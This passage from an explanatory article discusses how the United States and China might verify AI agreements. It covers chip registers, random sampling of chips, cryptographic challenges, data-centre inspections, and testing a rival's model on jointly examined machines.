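A warning channel leaves each state free to oversee its developers as it likes. If the United States and China wanted to promise each other something more demanding, such as a limit on the size of training runs, each would need to know that the other was complying.

The understanding on military AI would be very hard to verify. To check whether a person approved a strike, each army would need to see the software and procedures inside the other's command posts, which neither would allow. Even after a check, a software update could change within hours whether a person has to approve strikes.

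Large training runs are easier to watch because they need buildings, power and tens of thousands of chips. Belfield describes checks of increasing intrusiveness:

- A register would give every advanced chip a number and record who holds it.
- Inspectors would look for random samples of those chips at the sites where the register places them.
- Data centres would report how they used their chips. Inspectors could test these reports by sending cryptographic challenges to some of the chips, because one that is busy with a secret training run would fail to answer in time.
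- Inspectors would visit data centres to make sure nobody had tampered with the equipment.

Random sampling is an efficient way to check registered chips. If a state had secretly moved 2% of them, an inspector who looked for 150 registered chips chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But sampling would miss smuggled chips and any that a Chinese factory made and never declared, because they aren't on the register. To find those, inspectors would also need access to the factories, or intelligence good enough to find an undeclared data centre from its power supply.

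The checks also depend on the most capable models continuing to need huge amounts of computing. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better methods meant that smaller or more scattered training runs were enough. None of the checks would show whether a model was safe, either. Inspectors would have to test the model to find that out, and each government would worry that the other's inspectors might learn how to copy it.

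A government might be able to test a rival's model on machines that both sides had examined, with inspectors receiving only the results agreed on beforehand. The two governments could practise on an open-weight model, which has no secret weights to steal. This would suit the exchange of testing methods that Bessent hoped for, and any disagreement would be about the method.

Both sides would also have to admit foreigners to sites they now keep closed to them. The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile sites only in 1988, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 25 years after they opened their hotline.
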